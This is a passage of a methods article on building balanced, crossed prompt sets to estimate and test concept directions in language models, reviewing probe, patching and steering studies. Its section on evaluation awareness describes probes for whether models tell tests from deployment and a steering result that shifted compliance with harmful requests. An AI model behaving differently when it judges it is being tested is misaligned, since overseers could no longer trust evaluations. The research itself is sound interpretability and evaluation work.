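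A researcher can estimate the accuracy from a pilot set without knowing V or L. They split the pilot into two balanced halves, keeping all versions of a scenario in the same half, and compute the cosine h between the directions from the two halves. The direction from the whole pilot then has an expected cosine of √(2h/(1 + h)) with the true one. With 200 prompts and a difference of length 10, h would be about 0.38, which gives the 0.74 in the table.

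Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly directions in Llama 2-7B-Chat converge as prompt pairs are added. For each of 36 behaviours, the reference direction was the mean activation difference over 500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer at the end. Random subsets of 100 pairs gave a cosine above 0.9 with the reference for most behaviours, and subsets of 150 pairs gave more than 0.95. These cosines slightly overstate similarity to the direction from unlimited pairs, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. By the same algebra as above, a cosine of 0.95 with the reference corresponds to about 0.93 with the direction from unlimited pairs. Prompts that share less text are noisier, so they would probably need larger samples.

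The raw difference between the two groups usually gets shorter as the set grows, because noise adds to its length and averaging over more prompts reduces the noise. In the example with L = 10, the estimated difference has a typical length of 13.5 with 200 prompts and 11.0 with 800. This may explain why larger sets of contrasting examples produced smaller raw differences but better steering in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025).

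### More scenarios or more repeats

The formulas so far count only the noise between prompts in a cell. The effect of register also differs from one scenario to another, and repeating the same scenarios doesn't average this variation out. If the effect has standard deviation τ across scenarios and the set contains S of them, the variance of the average effect is

τ²/S + 4σ²/N

With σ = τ = 1 and 200 prompts, the standard error depends heavily on how the researcher divides the prompts:

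| Scenarios | Prompts per scenario in each register | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.17 |

With ten scenarios, the standard error can't fall below 0.32, however many paraphrases the researcher adds. The number of topics limits the standard error in the same way if the direction is supposed to work on topics outside the set.

A factor with few levels can limit the accuracy of a direction even if it explains little of the variance. Robertson and colleagues used a crossed set of five instruction pairs and 100 questions for each behaviour. Questions accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in direction and instruction pairs for only 16 per cent. The other 42 per cent was interaction and noise, which can't be separated with only one vector per cell.

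However, the final direction averages over 100 questions and only five instruction pairs. If we treat both as random samples from all the questions and instructions the researchers could have used, the published shares imply that about 90 per cent of the variance of the average comes from the instruction pairs. Doubling the number of questions would reduce this variance by only 5 per cent. Using ten pairs with 50 questions each would reduce it by 38 per cent with the same number of vectors.

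Robertson and colleagues concluded that the instruction pairs had too little effect to matter, because reweighting the five pairs barely changed the direction. We can't infer from this what direction five different pairs would have given.

Repeats are more useful for detecting interactions. Camacho and Sorochan Armstrong (2024), in *Population Power Curves in ASCA with Permutation Testing*, simulated a design that would correspond to four topics, three registers and four scenarios per topic, or 48 prompts. All effects had the same standard deviation. They then doubled the set in different ways and calculated the power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect:

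| How the set grew to 96 prompts | Topic and register | Scenario, and topic × register |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt repeated | Above 80% | Above 80% |
| Twice as many topics | Close to 100% | About 50% |

(The figures for topic are too high, because its test is only approximate and reports effects too often.)

Some repeats are necessary because the split-half method that Houghton and colleagues used to separate interactions from noise needs at least two independent prompts in each cell.

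Different scenarios can serve as these repeats. If 50 scenarios appear in the formal medical cell, 25 can go into each half. Paraphrases of the same scenario are needed only to study how scenarios interact with the other factors.

### Leaving out cells on purpose

A fractional design uses a carefully chosen part of the full set. Suppose a fourth factor is point of view, coded p = +1 for first person and p = −1 for third person. Crossing it with topic, register and format makes 16 cells. A half fraction keeps the eight cells in which p = t r f. (Statisticians usually call the factors A to D and write this rule as D = ABC.)

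| Topic | Register | Format | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Formal | List | First person |
| Medicine | Formal | Prose | Third person |
| Medicine | Casual | List | Third person |
| Medicine | Casual | Prose | First person |
| Sport | Formal | List | Third person |
| Sport | Formal | Prose | First person |
| Sport | Casual | List | First person |
| Sport | Casual | Prose | Third person |

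Every combination of any three factors still occurs exactly once. But the column for point of view is now identical to the column for the interaction of the other three factors, so the data determine only the sum of the two effects. This is aliasing. Multiplying both sides of p = t r f by other codes, and using the fact that each code squared is 1, gives the complete list:

| Effect | Its alias |
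|---|---|
| Topic | Register × format × point of view |
| Register | Topic × format × point of view |
| Format | Topic × register × point of view |
| Point of view | Topic × register × format |
| Topic × register | Format × point of view |
| Topic × format | Register × point of view |
| Topic × point of view | Register × format |

The main-effect estimates are correct if the three-way interactions are negligible. This assumption is usually justified by the effect hierarchy principle, that lower-order effects tend to be larger than higher-order ones. It is plausible for factors such as register and format, but not for tasks like the month arithmetic above, where the model needed the three-way interaction to answer. The two-way interactions are still confounded in pairs.

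A more drastic fraction fits three factors into four cells with the rule f = t r (or C = AB). It keeps formal medical lists, casual medical prose, formal sports prose and casual sports lists. The aliases are now two-way interactions:

| Effect | Its alias |
|---|---|
| Topic | Register × format |
| Register | Topic × format |
| Format | Topic × register |

In the eight-cell example, the true difference between lists and prose is (−2, 2). These four cells give (−2, 4), which is 18 degrees off in direction, because the estimate includes the interaction between topic and register.

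Real interactions can distort the estimated direction more. Houghton and colleagues measured an interaction between word and grammatical class that was larger than the class effect in all six of their models. An aliased interaction as long as the main effect and orthogonal to it would reduce the cosine between the estimated and true directions to 0.71. The four-cell fraction is therefore a poor choice for estimating concept directions unless there is separate evidence that the two-way interactions are small.

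Running only a fraction of the cells also doesn't reduce the number of prompts required for a given precision. With the total number of prompts fixed, halving the number of cells doubles the prompts in each one, which halves the variance of each cell mean. But each mean then has twice the weight in the estimate, so each cell contributes twice as much variance. Because there are half as many cells, the total variance stays the same. Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, proves that, averaged over the possible fractions, a fraction is more precise than the full design only to the extent that the aliased effects vary from unit to unit. The usual standard errors don't show this gain.

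Chen also shows how to use the full set if the researcher assumes that the aliased effects are zero. Each half of the set then gives a valid estimate, and the researcher can give more weight to the more precise one. If the average within-cell variances of the halves are 1 and 4, the weighted estimate has a variance of 4 × 1.6/N, compared with 4 × 2.5/N for equal weights. Chen warns against using a significance test to choose between the two estimates, because the resulting confidence intervals may contain the true value less often than they should.

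A fraction therefore makes sense mainly when each cell takes separate work, such as writing instructions by hand, or when there are more cells than prompts. It can also let the same number of prompts cover twice as many scenarios. Instead of writing each scenario for all 16 cells, a researcher can write a random half of the scenarios for the 8 cells with p = t r f and the rest for the 8 cells with p = −t r f. Each scenario still has equally many prompts at both levels of every factor, so any shift the scenario itself causes in the activations cancels from the main effects. The aliases have opposite signs in the two halves, so they cancel when the main effects are averaged across the halves.

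### Orthogonal arrays

Orthogonal arrays extend this idea to more factors and levels. An array is a list of cells, and its strength is the number of factors it crosses at a time. In an array of strength 2, every pair of levels from any two factors occurs equally often. In an array of strength 3, the same is true of every combination of levels from any three factors. The half fraction above has strength 3, while the four-cell fraction and the Latin square used earlier have strength 2.

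*Data-Adaptive Rerandomization for 2^K Factorial Designs* (Han and Deng, 2026) includes a table of ±1 codes for three factors, with eight rows and seven columns, one column for each main effect and interaction. Assigning a separate factor to each column fits seven factors into eight cells, instead of the 128 in a full factorial. But each main effect is then aliased with other effects, including three two-way interactions.

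For the five factors with four levels each, the options are:

| Cells | Strength | What the array separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 5 | All effects |
| 256 | 4 | Main effects and two-way interactions from each other |
| 64 | 3 | Main effects from two-way interactions, but not two-way interactions from each other |
| 16 | 2 | Main effects from each other only |

The 64-cell array is a reasonable compromise for someone who needs only main effects. The 16-cell array has the same problem as the four-cell fraction.

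### Randomizing minor properties

Names, cities, greetings and punctuation can all shift activations, but few researchers need a separate estimate of each effect. They can instead choose these properties at random for each prompt, independently of the crossed factors. In a set of 200 prompts, a random two-level property typically has a correlation of about 0.07 with register, positive or negative, so some of its effect is included in the estimated register direction. This error averages to zero over repeated draws, so it is noise rather than systematic bias.

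If changing a property moves activations by 2g, randomizing it adds |g|² to V. In the example with 200 prompts and a register difference of length 10, randomizing 20 minor properties that each shift activations as far as register does would add 500 to V and lower the expected cosine from 0.74 to 0.72. Keeping a property at one level avoids this small reduction, but the result then applies only to that level.

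A program has to make the random draw, because a writing model that picks its own names may use some of them more often in certain cells. The researcher should also record the drawn levels, so that a regression can adjust for them.

One unlucky draw can still leave a property unbalanced. Rerandomization repeats the draw until the properties are sufficiently balanced across the factors. This can remove nearly all of the variance that chance imbalances in those properties add to an estimate. Han and Deng refine the method by giving priority to the effects the researcher cares about most. They use a random part of the data to learn which properties matter for each effect, then balance those properties in the rest. For prompts, simply redrawing before anyone writes the text is probably enough.

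### Budgets in recent studies

Prompt sets for a single direction usually contain several hundred pairs. Braun used 250 by default. *Representation Without Control* spreads its 756 pairs over domains that include finance, academic work and casinos, so its direction depends less on any one subject.

Several studies in 2026 used far fewer stories than the full emotion-by-topic set. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) set out to compare the emotional course of real and simulated witness testimony. They crossed 23 emotions with 25 topics and had a model write five stories per cell, 2,875 in total. When they tested the resulting emotion vectors on 40 further stories per emotion, the correct emotion ranked 3.9 out of 23 on average, compared with 12 for guessing. The researchers note that this shows only that the vectors can distinguish the emotions used to build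 them.

The 25 topics also have much in common, since in most of them someone learns something unexpected, such as a parent's old arrest record. Comparing the emotions cancels the effect of this shared element but not its interactions with emotion, so the vectors may describe emotions as people feel them after a surprise. With the same budget, a wider range of topics with one story per cell would probably have worked better.

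*Emotion2Skill* (2026) uses 100 stories for each of 27 emotions and averages each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, as the original study did with longer stories. Its stories have a mean length of only 67 tokens, which leaves about 17 tokens to average in a typical story and makes each story's activation noisier than it needs to be.

Topic and emotion are not fully crossed in the sets that van der Ben and colleagues used. The sets contain 100 topics but only nine stories per emotion, so each emotion can cover at most nine topics.

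The last column of this table gives the expected cosine for a single emotion vector if V is ten times the vector's squared length. That ratio is only an illustration, and the column ignores differences in story length and topics:

| Set | Emotions | Stories per emotion | Total | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, as in Hollowell | 171 | 1,200 | 205,200 | 0.996 |
| Vetticaden and colleagues | 23 | 125 | 2,875 | 0.96 |
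| *Emotion2Skill* | 27 | 100 | 2,700 | 0.95 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues, per writer | 171 | 9 | 1,539 | 0.69 |

Van der Ben and colleagues nevertheless found strong correlations with human ratings of valence. The amount of data helps explain this, since an axis from pleasant to unpleasant emotions draws on all 1,539 stories, whereas the vector for one emotion draws on nine. Even so, the axis was not always stable. When Apertus-8B processed its own stories, no two layers had valence directions with an absolute cosine above 0.49, which the researchers say may indicate noise.

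Hollowell found that the valence axis held up when he used fewer emotions, but the arousal axis matched human ratings only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions. He therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated. A set with 23 or 27 emotions may be adequate for the individual vectors, but it gives only weak evidence about how emotions are arranged overall.

### Deciding which factors to cross

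The following procedure is for a researcher who wants one concept direction and has a limited number of prompts:

1. List the properties that could vary with the concept. Cross those that often accompany it in ordinary text and are likely to shift activations strongly, as well as any that will vary when the direction is in use. Randomize the minor ones, and fix those whose other levels don't matter.
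2. Give each crossed factor two levels, unless the question is about the levels themselves. Use many topics if the direction has to work on new ones.
3. Write a balanced pilot of about 200 prompts. Estimate the accuracy of the direction from its two halves, and measure the interactions with the concept in the same way. If a factor has a small main effect and small interactions, randomize it in the main set instead of crossing it.
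4. Calculate N for the accuracy required. In the example with a difference of length 10, a cosine of 0.95 takes about 1,500 prompts. If the direction has to be equally accurate within each topic, every topic needs that many.
5. Spend the prompts on scenarios before paraphrases. With four two-level factors, 1,504 prompts are enough for 94 scenarios in all 16 cells, or for 188 scenarios in eight cells each.
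6. If there are fewer than two prompts per cell, reduce the number of levels first, then randomize the least important factor. Use a fraction only after that, and choose one in which no main effect has a two-way interaction as its alias. With 1,500 prompts, there is room for nine two-level factors before this becomes necessary, although it would be hard to write natural prompts for all 512 cells.

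## Testing whether the directions really are separate

A direction estimated precisely from a balanced set may still fail in some combinations of levels, and the prompts may still contain confounds that nobody coded. High accuracy on held-out prompts from the same cells doesn't rule out either problem. When activations have thousands of coordinates, a linear probe can almost always split eight cell means into any two groups, including groups that correspond to no single concept, and still score well on new prompts from those cells.

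### Training on some cells and testing on others

A cross-cell test fits a direction or probe on some cells and tests it on cells that combine the factors differently. For example, a researcher could train a topic probe to tell medicine from sport using only formal prompts, test it on casual ones, then repeat with the registers swapped and average the two scores.

The method comes from neuroscience. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in monkeys that had to respond to four images under two sets of rules, which alternated without warning. They trained a linear classifier to identify the current rules in some of the eight conditions and tested it in the others. They call the classifier's score in the held-out conditions cross-condition generalization performance.

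If each condition had its own unrelated pattern of activity, a classifier trained on all eight conditions would still identify the rules on new trials, but one trained on only some conditions would be at chance on the rest. In all three brain areas studied, classifiers trained on only some conditions performed above chance on the rest for several variables, including the rules, which the monkeys could only infer.

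The choice of training cells matters. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) uses two colours, two shapes and two widths, and averages over 36 ways of dividing the eight conditions into training and test sets. The equivalent in the medical set is to train on two of the four medical cells and two of the four sport cells, which also gives 6 × 6 = 36 splits. The training prompts for both topics have the same average register and format in only eight of these splits.

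The most extreme splits train the probe on formal medicine and casual sport, then test it on casual medicine and formal sport. The training difference is then 2a + 2b and the test difference is 2a − 2b. If a and b are orthogonal, the probe ranks the test prompts correctly only if topic shifts activations further than register does. Lu's correctness direction scored below chance on the conflict cells for a similar reason. An average over all 36 splits therefore partly measures which factor is stronger. The matched splits are better for testing whether the topic direction carries over.

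As with split halves, all versions of a scenario also have to stay on the same side. Otherwise a probe can recognise the casual version of a question it saw in formal prose. What a test can rule out depends on what the researcher holds out:

| Held out | Explanation that a good score makes less likely |
|---|---|
| Single prompts | The probe fits noise in the training prompts |
| Whole scenarios, in all their versions | It recognises particular scenarios |
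| One register, for both topics | It works only in the other register |
| One topic, for a formality direction | It depends on the topics in training |
| Everything from one source or writer | It recognises that source or writer |

### Reading the score

A probe can fail a cross-cell test even when its direction is good. In the eight-cell example, the formal prose cells have means of (10, 7) for medicine and (6, 5) for sport. Using their difference, (4, 2), as the probe direction gives scores of 54 and 34, so the natural threshold is the midpoint, 44. Casual prose scores 34 for medicine and 22 for sport, so the probe labels both as sport and gets 50 per cent right. It still ranks every medical cell above the sport cell in the same register. The change in register shifts all the scores because the register direction overlaps with (4, 2). Such a shift doesn't affect AUROC within the held-out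 register, so AUROC is worth reporting alongside accuracy.

A score well below chance can mean that the direction has reversed. In the earlier example with a strong interaction, formality changed medical text by (2, 4) and sports text by (2, −4). A direction fitted on medical text would rank casual sports text as more formal than formal sports text. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (2026) reports a similar result from a task in which people chase prey on a screen. A classifier trained to tell whether the player was on the left or right scored 0.73 when tested on the position of the chosen prey and 0.32 on the position of the unchosen prey. The paper attributes the second score to an inverted axis.

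Directions can pass this test even when they differ between cells. In the eight-cell example, the topic directions for formal text, (4, 2), and casual text, (4, −2), are 53 degrees apart, but a direction from either register ranks the topics correctly in the other if the noise is low. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* (2023) predicts on theoretical grounds that the test will produce false positives for invariance, and reports finding them in recordings from the visual cortex. The cosine between the directions from different cells, corrected for noise with split halves, measures how similar they are.

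### How cross-validation can undo the balance

Some scores below chance come from the test procedure and have nothing to do with the activations. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, give an example with four brain-scanning runs. Each run contains one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so order is counterbalanced. Suppose the conditions have no effect, but every first trial measures 10 and every second trial 20:

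| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The means are equal, as they should be. In runs 2 to 4, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3, so a classifier trained on those runs learns that high values mean A. In run 1, A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. Accuracy is 0 per cent whichever run is held out, because removing a run leaves the training data with the opposite imbalance to the test data.

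The equivalent mistake with prompts is to hold out one cell at a time. Suppose topic has no effect and register shifts activations by b for formal prompts and −b for casual ones. With casual medicine held out, the medical training prompts average b and the sport prompts average zero. The held-out prompts are at −b, closer to the sport average, so a classifier that picks the nearer average labels them all sport. It also mislabels each of the other cells when that cell is held out.

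The error can also hide a real effect. If topic shifts activations by an orthogonal vector a, with little noise and no interaction, the same classifier still misclassifies every held-out cell when b is more than about 15 per cent longer than a.

Holding out a whole register avoids this problem, because the remaining prompts on both topics share the other register. Holding out whole scenarios also avoids it if each scenario appears in every register and format. Görgen and colleagues do the equivalent by leaving out one run of each order, which gives 50 per cent every time. They also chose the order at random for each run. The average over many experiments was then 50 per cent, but three eighths of them gave 0 per cent, half gave 75 per cent and one eighth gave 100 per cent.

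Their general advice is to run the same analysis on the design itself. For a prompt set, this means replacing each activation with a property of the prompt, such as its register code, length or source, and repeating the whole train-and-test procedure for each property. The topic code should give 100 per cent accuracy, and anything irrelevant to topic should give 50 per cent. They also recommend testing simulated noise. A standard t-test would miss the problem in their example because the two conditions have identical averages. Most of these checks require no activations, so researchers can do them before running the model.

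### Detecting evaluation or detecting its format

Devbunova applied a crossed design to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Earlier studies had trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from users' chat messages. Benchmark questions usually have a rigid layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options, so the probes could have been detecting the layout.

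Devbunova therefore crossed context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or casual). The benchmark evaluation prompts came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard question sets. The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. For the benchmark deployment prompts, another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions. The casual evaluation prompts were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.

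The probes were logistic regressions on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One kind was trained on the two usual cells, benchmark evaluation and casual deployment, and the other on all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each classified as evaluation at layer 24:

| Context and format | Trained on two cells | Trained on four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
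| Evaluation, casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe followed format almost perfectly. It missed every casual evaluation prompt and misclassified 94.5 per cent of the deployment prompts in benchmark format. Training on all four cells cut this error to 7.2 per cent, and the results were similar in the other layers.

The benchmark questions originally had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. To control for this difference, Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins and matched the questions in each bin with the same number of ShareGPT messages, leaving 1,076 prompts per group. Length therefore can't explain how the first probe distinguished its two training groups.

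The second control was an audit for leaked answers. DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in an answer when it rewrote a message as a benchmark question. When Devbunova removed these answers, the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the first probe classified as evaluation rose from 55–70 per cent to 94–95 per cent. The leaked answers had reduced the measured format effect, perhaps because real benchmark questions don't include them. Rewriting messages in academic language without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe responded to the template and not to formal register.

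### What remained confounded

The results for the probe trained on four cells are harder to interpret because all of the deployment prompts come from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts do. If we replaced the activations with a code for each prompt's source, as Görgen and colleagues recommend, a classifier would predict the context perfectly. The probe may have learned what ShareGPT messages are usually about, and much of that content remains after the prompts are rewritten.

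The rewriting adds another confound. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the deployment prompts in benchmark format but none of the evaluation prompts in that format, so its style also predicts the label. Length is again a problem, because Devbunova matched it only between the two usual cells. The MuTual lines are shorter than the ShareGPT messages, and the real benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the rewritten messages, so evaluation prompts are shorter in both formats.

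It is also unclear what in the casual evaluation prompts could indicate an evaluation, since the opening line of a dialogue contains no question to answer and nothing else that marks it as part of a test. Devbunova describes this cell as an approximation. A probe that labels all of these lines "evaluation" has more likely learned to recognise MuTual than to detect evaluation contexts.

AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests used to test model safety, but neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from them as evaluation. This supports the same conclusion, because a general evaluation detector should have flagged at least some of these prompts, unless the model itself doesn't associate such requests with testing.

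The 7.2 per cent comes from a standard 80/20 train-test split, so the training and test prompts came from the same sources. A stricter test would train on the benchmark format and test on the casual one. Recognising MMLU wouldn't help there, because the evaluation sources differ between the formats, but recognising ShareGPT still would, because it supplies the deployment prompts in both. Preventing this would require testing on deployment prompts from a second source that isn't used in training, and using the same model that rewrites the chat messages to rewrite benchmark questions as casual requests.

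The finding that the usual probes failed once format no longer matched context still stands, but it remains unproven that the repaired probe detects evaluation.

### Two later studies of evaluation awareness

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first asked the models to classify chat transcripts as evaluation or deployment. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

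They then gave models Devbunova's crossed set of 5,733 prompts. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well on the transcripts were close to chance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491 and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct from 0.676 to 0.508. These two models correctly classified benchmark-style evaluation prompts, but they also classified nearly all benchmark-style deployment prompts as evaluations.

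This test is less vulnerable to the source confound, because the models answered directly and had no labelled examples from which to learn that ShareGPT meant deployment. However, if some MuTual lines give no sign of being part of a test, the scores may understate how well the models can recognise one.

Nayan and colleagues trained probes on another set of evaluation and deployment questions, then tested them on reworded versions of held-out questions. AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even though rewording cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own answers from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent. They conclude that the internal signal doesn't depend on format. The test shows that the probes still work after paraphrasing, but a paraphrase keeps the content of the question, so any difference in content between evaluation and deployment questions could still produce the same score.

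Steering provides some evidence that the model uses the signal. Adding an evaluation direction at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its behaviour on three tasks, whereas adding random vectors did not. Steering towards "deployment" lowered its compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "evaluation" raised it by the same amount. Steering single layers in other models had almost no effect. The random vectors rule out a general effect of disturbing the activations, but they don't rule out the possibility that the direction represents benchmark format. Testing that would require a comparison with a benchmark-format vector computed within one context.

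Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. A larger model sorted the explanations into categories and agreed with human raters 93 per cent of the time. In models under 5 billion parameters, more than 90 per cent of the explanations concerned layout or artificial-looking details such as invented names. In models near 12 billion, about 60 per cent did, and about 35 per cent cited familiar benchmarks or considered the prompt's purpose.

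Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so they also estimated how much each token contributed to the classification in two Phi-3 models. The top 5 per cent of tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the signal in the smaller model and 45 per cent in the larger one. This is consistent with the larger model relying less on a few conspicuous markers, but a widely spread signal could also come from the style or subject of the whole prompt.

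All three studies found that small open models rely heavily on format, but the two later ones differ on how much size matters. In Nayan and colleagues' study, AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17. These results are compatible, since a larger model could use different cues without becoming much more accurate.

### The same concept in prose, code and mathematics

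A set with many levels allows stricter cross-cell tests. *Beyond Language* crosses 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens and finding a greatest common divisor, with six surface forms: English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. Each cell has three instances with different numbers or entities, for a total of 324 prompts. The study uses five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

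For each pair of forms, it trains a probe to identify the concept in one form and tests it on the other. Average accuracy was 33 per cent in GPT-2 XL and between 53 and 60 per cent in the other four models, well above the 5.6 per cent expected from guessing. However, these averages combine easy pairs, such as English and French, with harder ones, such as English and Python.

Projecting the activations onto the ten leading components of the concept averages raised accuracy to between 53 and 72 per cent. But the averages included every form and instance, so the subspace was computed partly from the test prompts.

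A better test is to compute the subspace from some of the concepts and apply it to the others. With nine concepts held out, accuracy was 29 to 36 per cent in the three models for which the paper lists results. The paper compares this with a baseline of 5.6 per cent, but guessing would give 11 per cent if the probe had to choose only among the nine held-out concepts. With three held out, accuracy was 38 to 45 per cent, and guessing among three would give 33 per cent. If the choices were limited to the held-out concepts, the evidence that the subspace extends to new concepts is weaker than the 5.6 per cent baseline suggests.

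### Changing one factor inside the model

Researchers test whether a model uses two concepts separately by changing one inside the model and checking whether the other stays the same. A probe only tests whether the concepts can be read from the activations.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. One prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian, and the other asked it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the last-token activation from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. Across 200 such pairs of prompts, the answer depended on the layer:

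| Layer copied | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Copying a middle layer therefore changed the language but not the concept. To change the concept but not the language, they copied activations at the end of the word to be translated, from a given layer onwards. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered "book" in Chinese. Together, the two experiments produced all four combinations of concept and language.

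They then averaged the activations for a concept over prompts with five different pairs of languages and inserted the average. If the model represented a concept differently in each language, this should have made the correct translation less probable. Instead, the correct translation became more probable, both in this model and in several others. Averaging over different prompts in a single pair of languages gave no such improvement. The words were simple and easy to picture, so abstract or culture-specific concepts may behave differently. The layer experiment separates language from concept by the layer at which each becomes available at the last token, so it provides little evidence about the angle between their directions at any one layer.

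*Beyond Language* also uses patching, but always inserts the same concept in a different form. It then measures how many of the ten most probable next tokens stay the same:

| Part of the activation replaced | Top ten tokens that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Everything | 44–56% |
| Ten directions with the most variance | 60–74% |
| Ten concept directions | 90–96% |
| Ten random directions | About 99% |

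The paper takes the third row as evidence that the concept directions carry reasoning content that works in any form, but random directions score even higher because replacing them changes almost nothing. A high score could mean that the two forms share the concept's representation, or that these ten directions have little influence on the next token. The paper's removal test suggests that their influence is limited, since in four of the five models, removing the ten concept directions changed the output probabilities less than a tenth as much as removing five form directions. The experiment needs a version that inserts a different concept, as Dumas and colleagues' does. If the directions carry the concept, the output should change to match the inserted one.

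A second weakness of token overlap is that it probably depends partly on which tokens each form of writing normally uses next. When the researchers replaced the whole activation, English prompts overlapped far more with mathematical notation (65 to 73 per cent) than with code (16 to 22 per cent). The paper attributes this to a divide between describing reasoning and carrying it out, but English and Chinese prose overlapped by only 27 to 50 per cent, although both describe the reasoning.

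### What a steering vector moves

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough crossed test of an intervention. The researchers computed steering vectors from pairs of scenarios in NormBank, a collection of social norms. On a boat, for example, cooking is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. Each prompt ended with the options A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and the researchers recorded the activation just before the answer.

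At that point, a model that has learned the norm is about to answer C for the chef and A for the engineer. The answer's meaning, label and row in the list are perfectly correlated, so the difference in means contains all three. Testing the vector with the same answer options can't show which of the three it changes.

Gao and colleagues therefore kept each vector fixed and varied the options. They crossed six assignments of meanings to labels, three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, which gives 108 conditions. In one condition, X means expected, Y means taboo and Z means normal, and the rows appear in the order Z, X, Y. If a vector from taboo to expected moves the meaning, it should favour X over Y. If it moves the label's position in the order of its set, it should favour Z over X, because Z is the last label in its set, as C was. If it moves the row, it should favour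 Y, now in the third row, over Z, now in the first.

The table shows how much steering changed the difference in log likelihood between the relevant two answers, averaged over the conditions in which the model understood the labels:

| Model | Meaning | Label | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

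The vector mainly moved the label in three of the four models, but in Qwen it moved the meaning more. The label effect was much weaker with new labels. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3. Much of the vector was therefore specific to the original letters.

Before steering, these models classified only 47 to 51 per cent of the scenarios correctly on average, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. But the pattern also held for the scenarios that a model got right under all six assignments of A, B and C.

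Gao and colleagues located the label effect by finding the directions in which a small change most affects the choice between A, B and C. The part of the vector along these directions made up 15.4 per cent of its squared length and retained 96.3 per cent of the label effect. The rest of the vector retained 1 per cent of the effect. A small component can therefore produce almost all of a vector's measured effect, so a low cosine with a confound doesn't show that the confound is harmless.

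Recording the activation at the end of the scenario, before the options appear, cut the label effect by 98 per cent. But this didn't produce a good vector for meaning, because the effect on meaning was also close to zero.

Results on other tasks were mixed. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, the same three models mainly followed the label and Qwen again followed the meaning. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, the average effect on meaning was larger than the effect on the label under every new assignment. Those vectors came from different layers and less closely matched prompts, so it isn't clear what caused the difference.

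Multiple-choice scores can also mislead when the options stay the same. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors for refusal and sycophancy in two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector made the models much more likely to choose the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but didn't increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector made free text more sycophantic without raising the multiple-choice score.

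Crossing the answer options when building the vector reduces the label problem. Gao and colleagues computed a direction under each of the six assignments, averaged the six directions and rescaled the result to the original length. In the 108 conditions, Llama and Gemma now followed the meaning more than the label, and Qwen did so more strongly than before. Mistral still followed the label slightly more than the meaning.

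The balanced vector looks worse on the original test, where its effect fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but its effect rose from 2.85 to 3.91 when the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected" instead of a letter.
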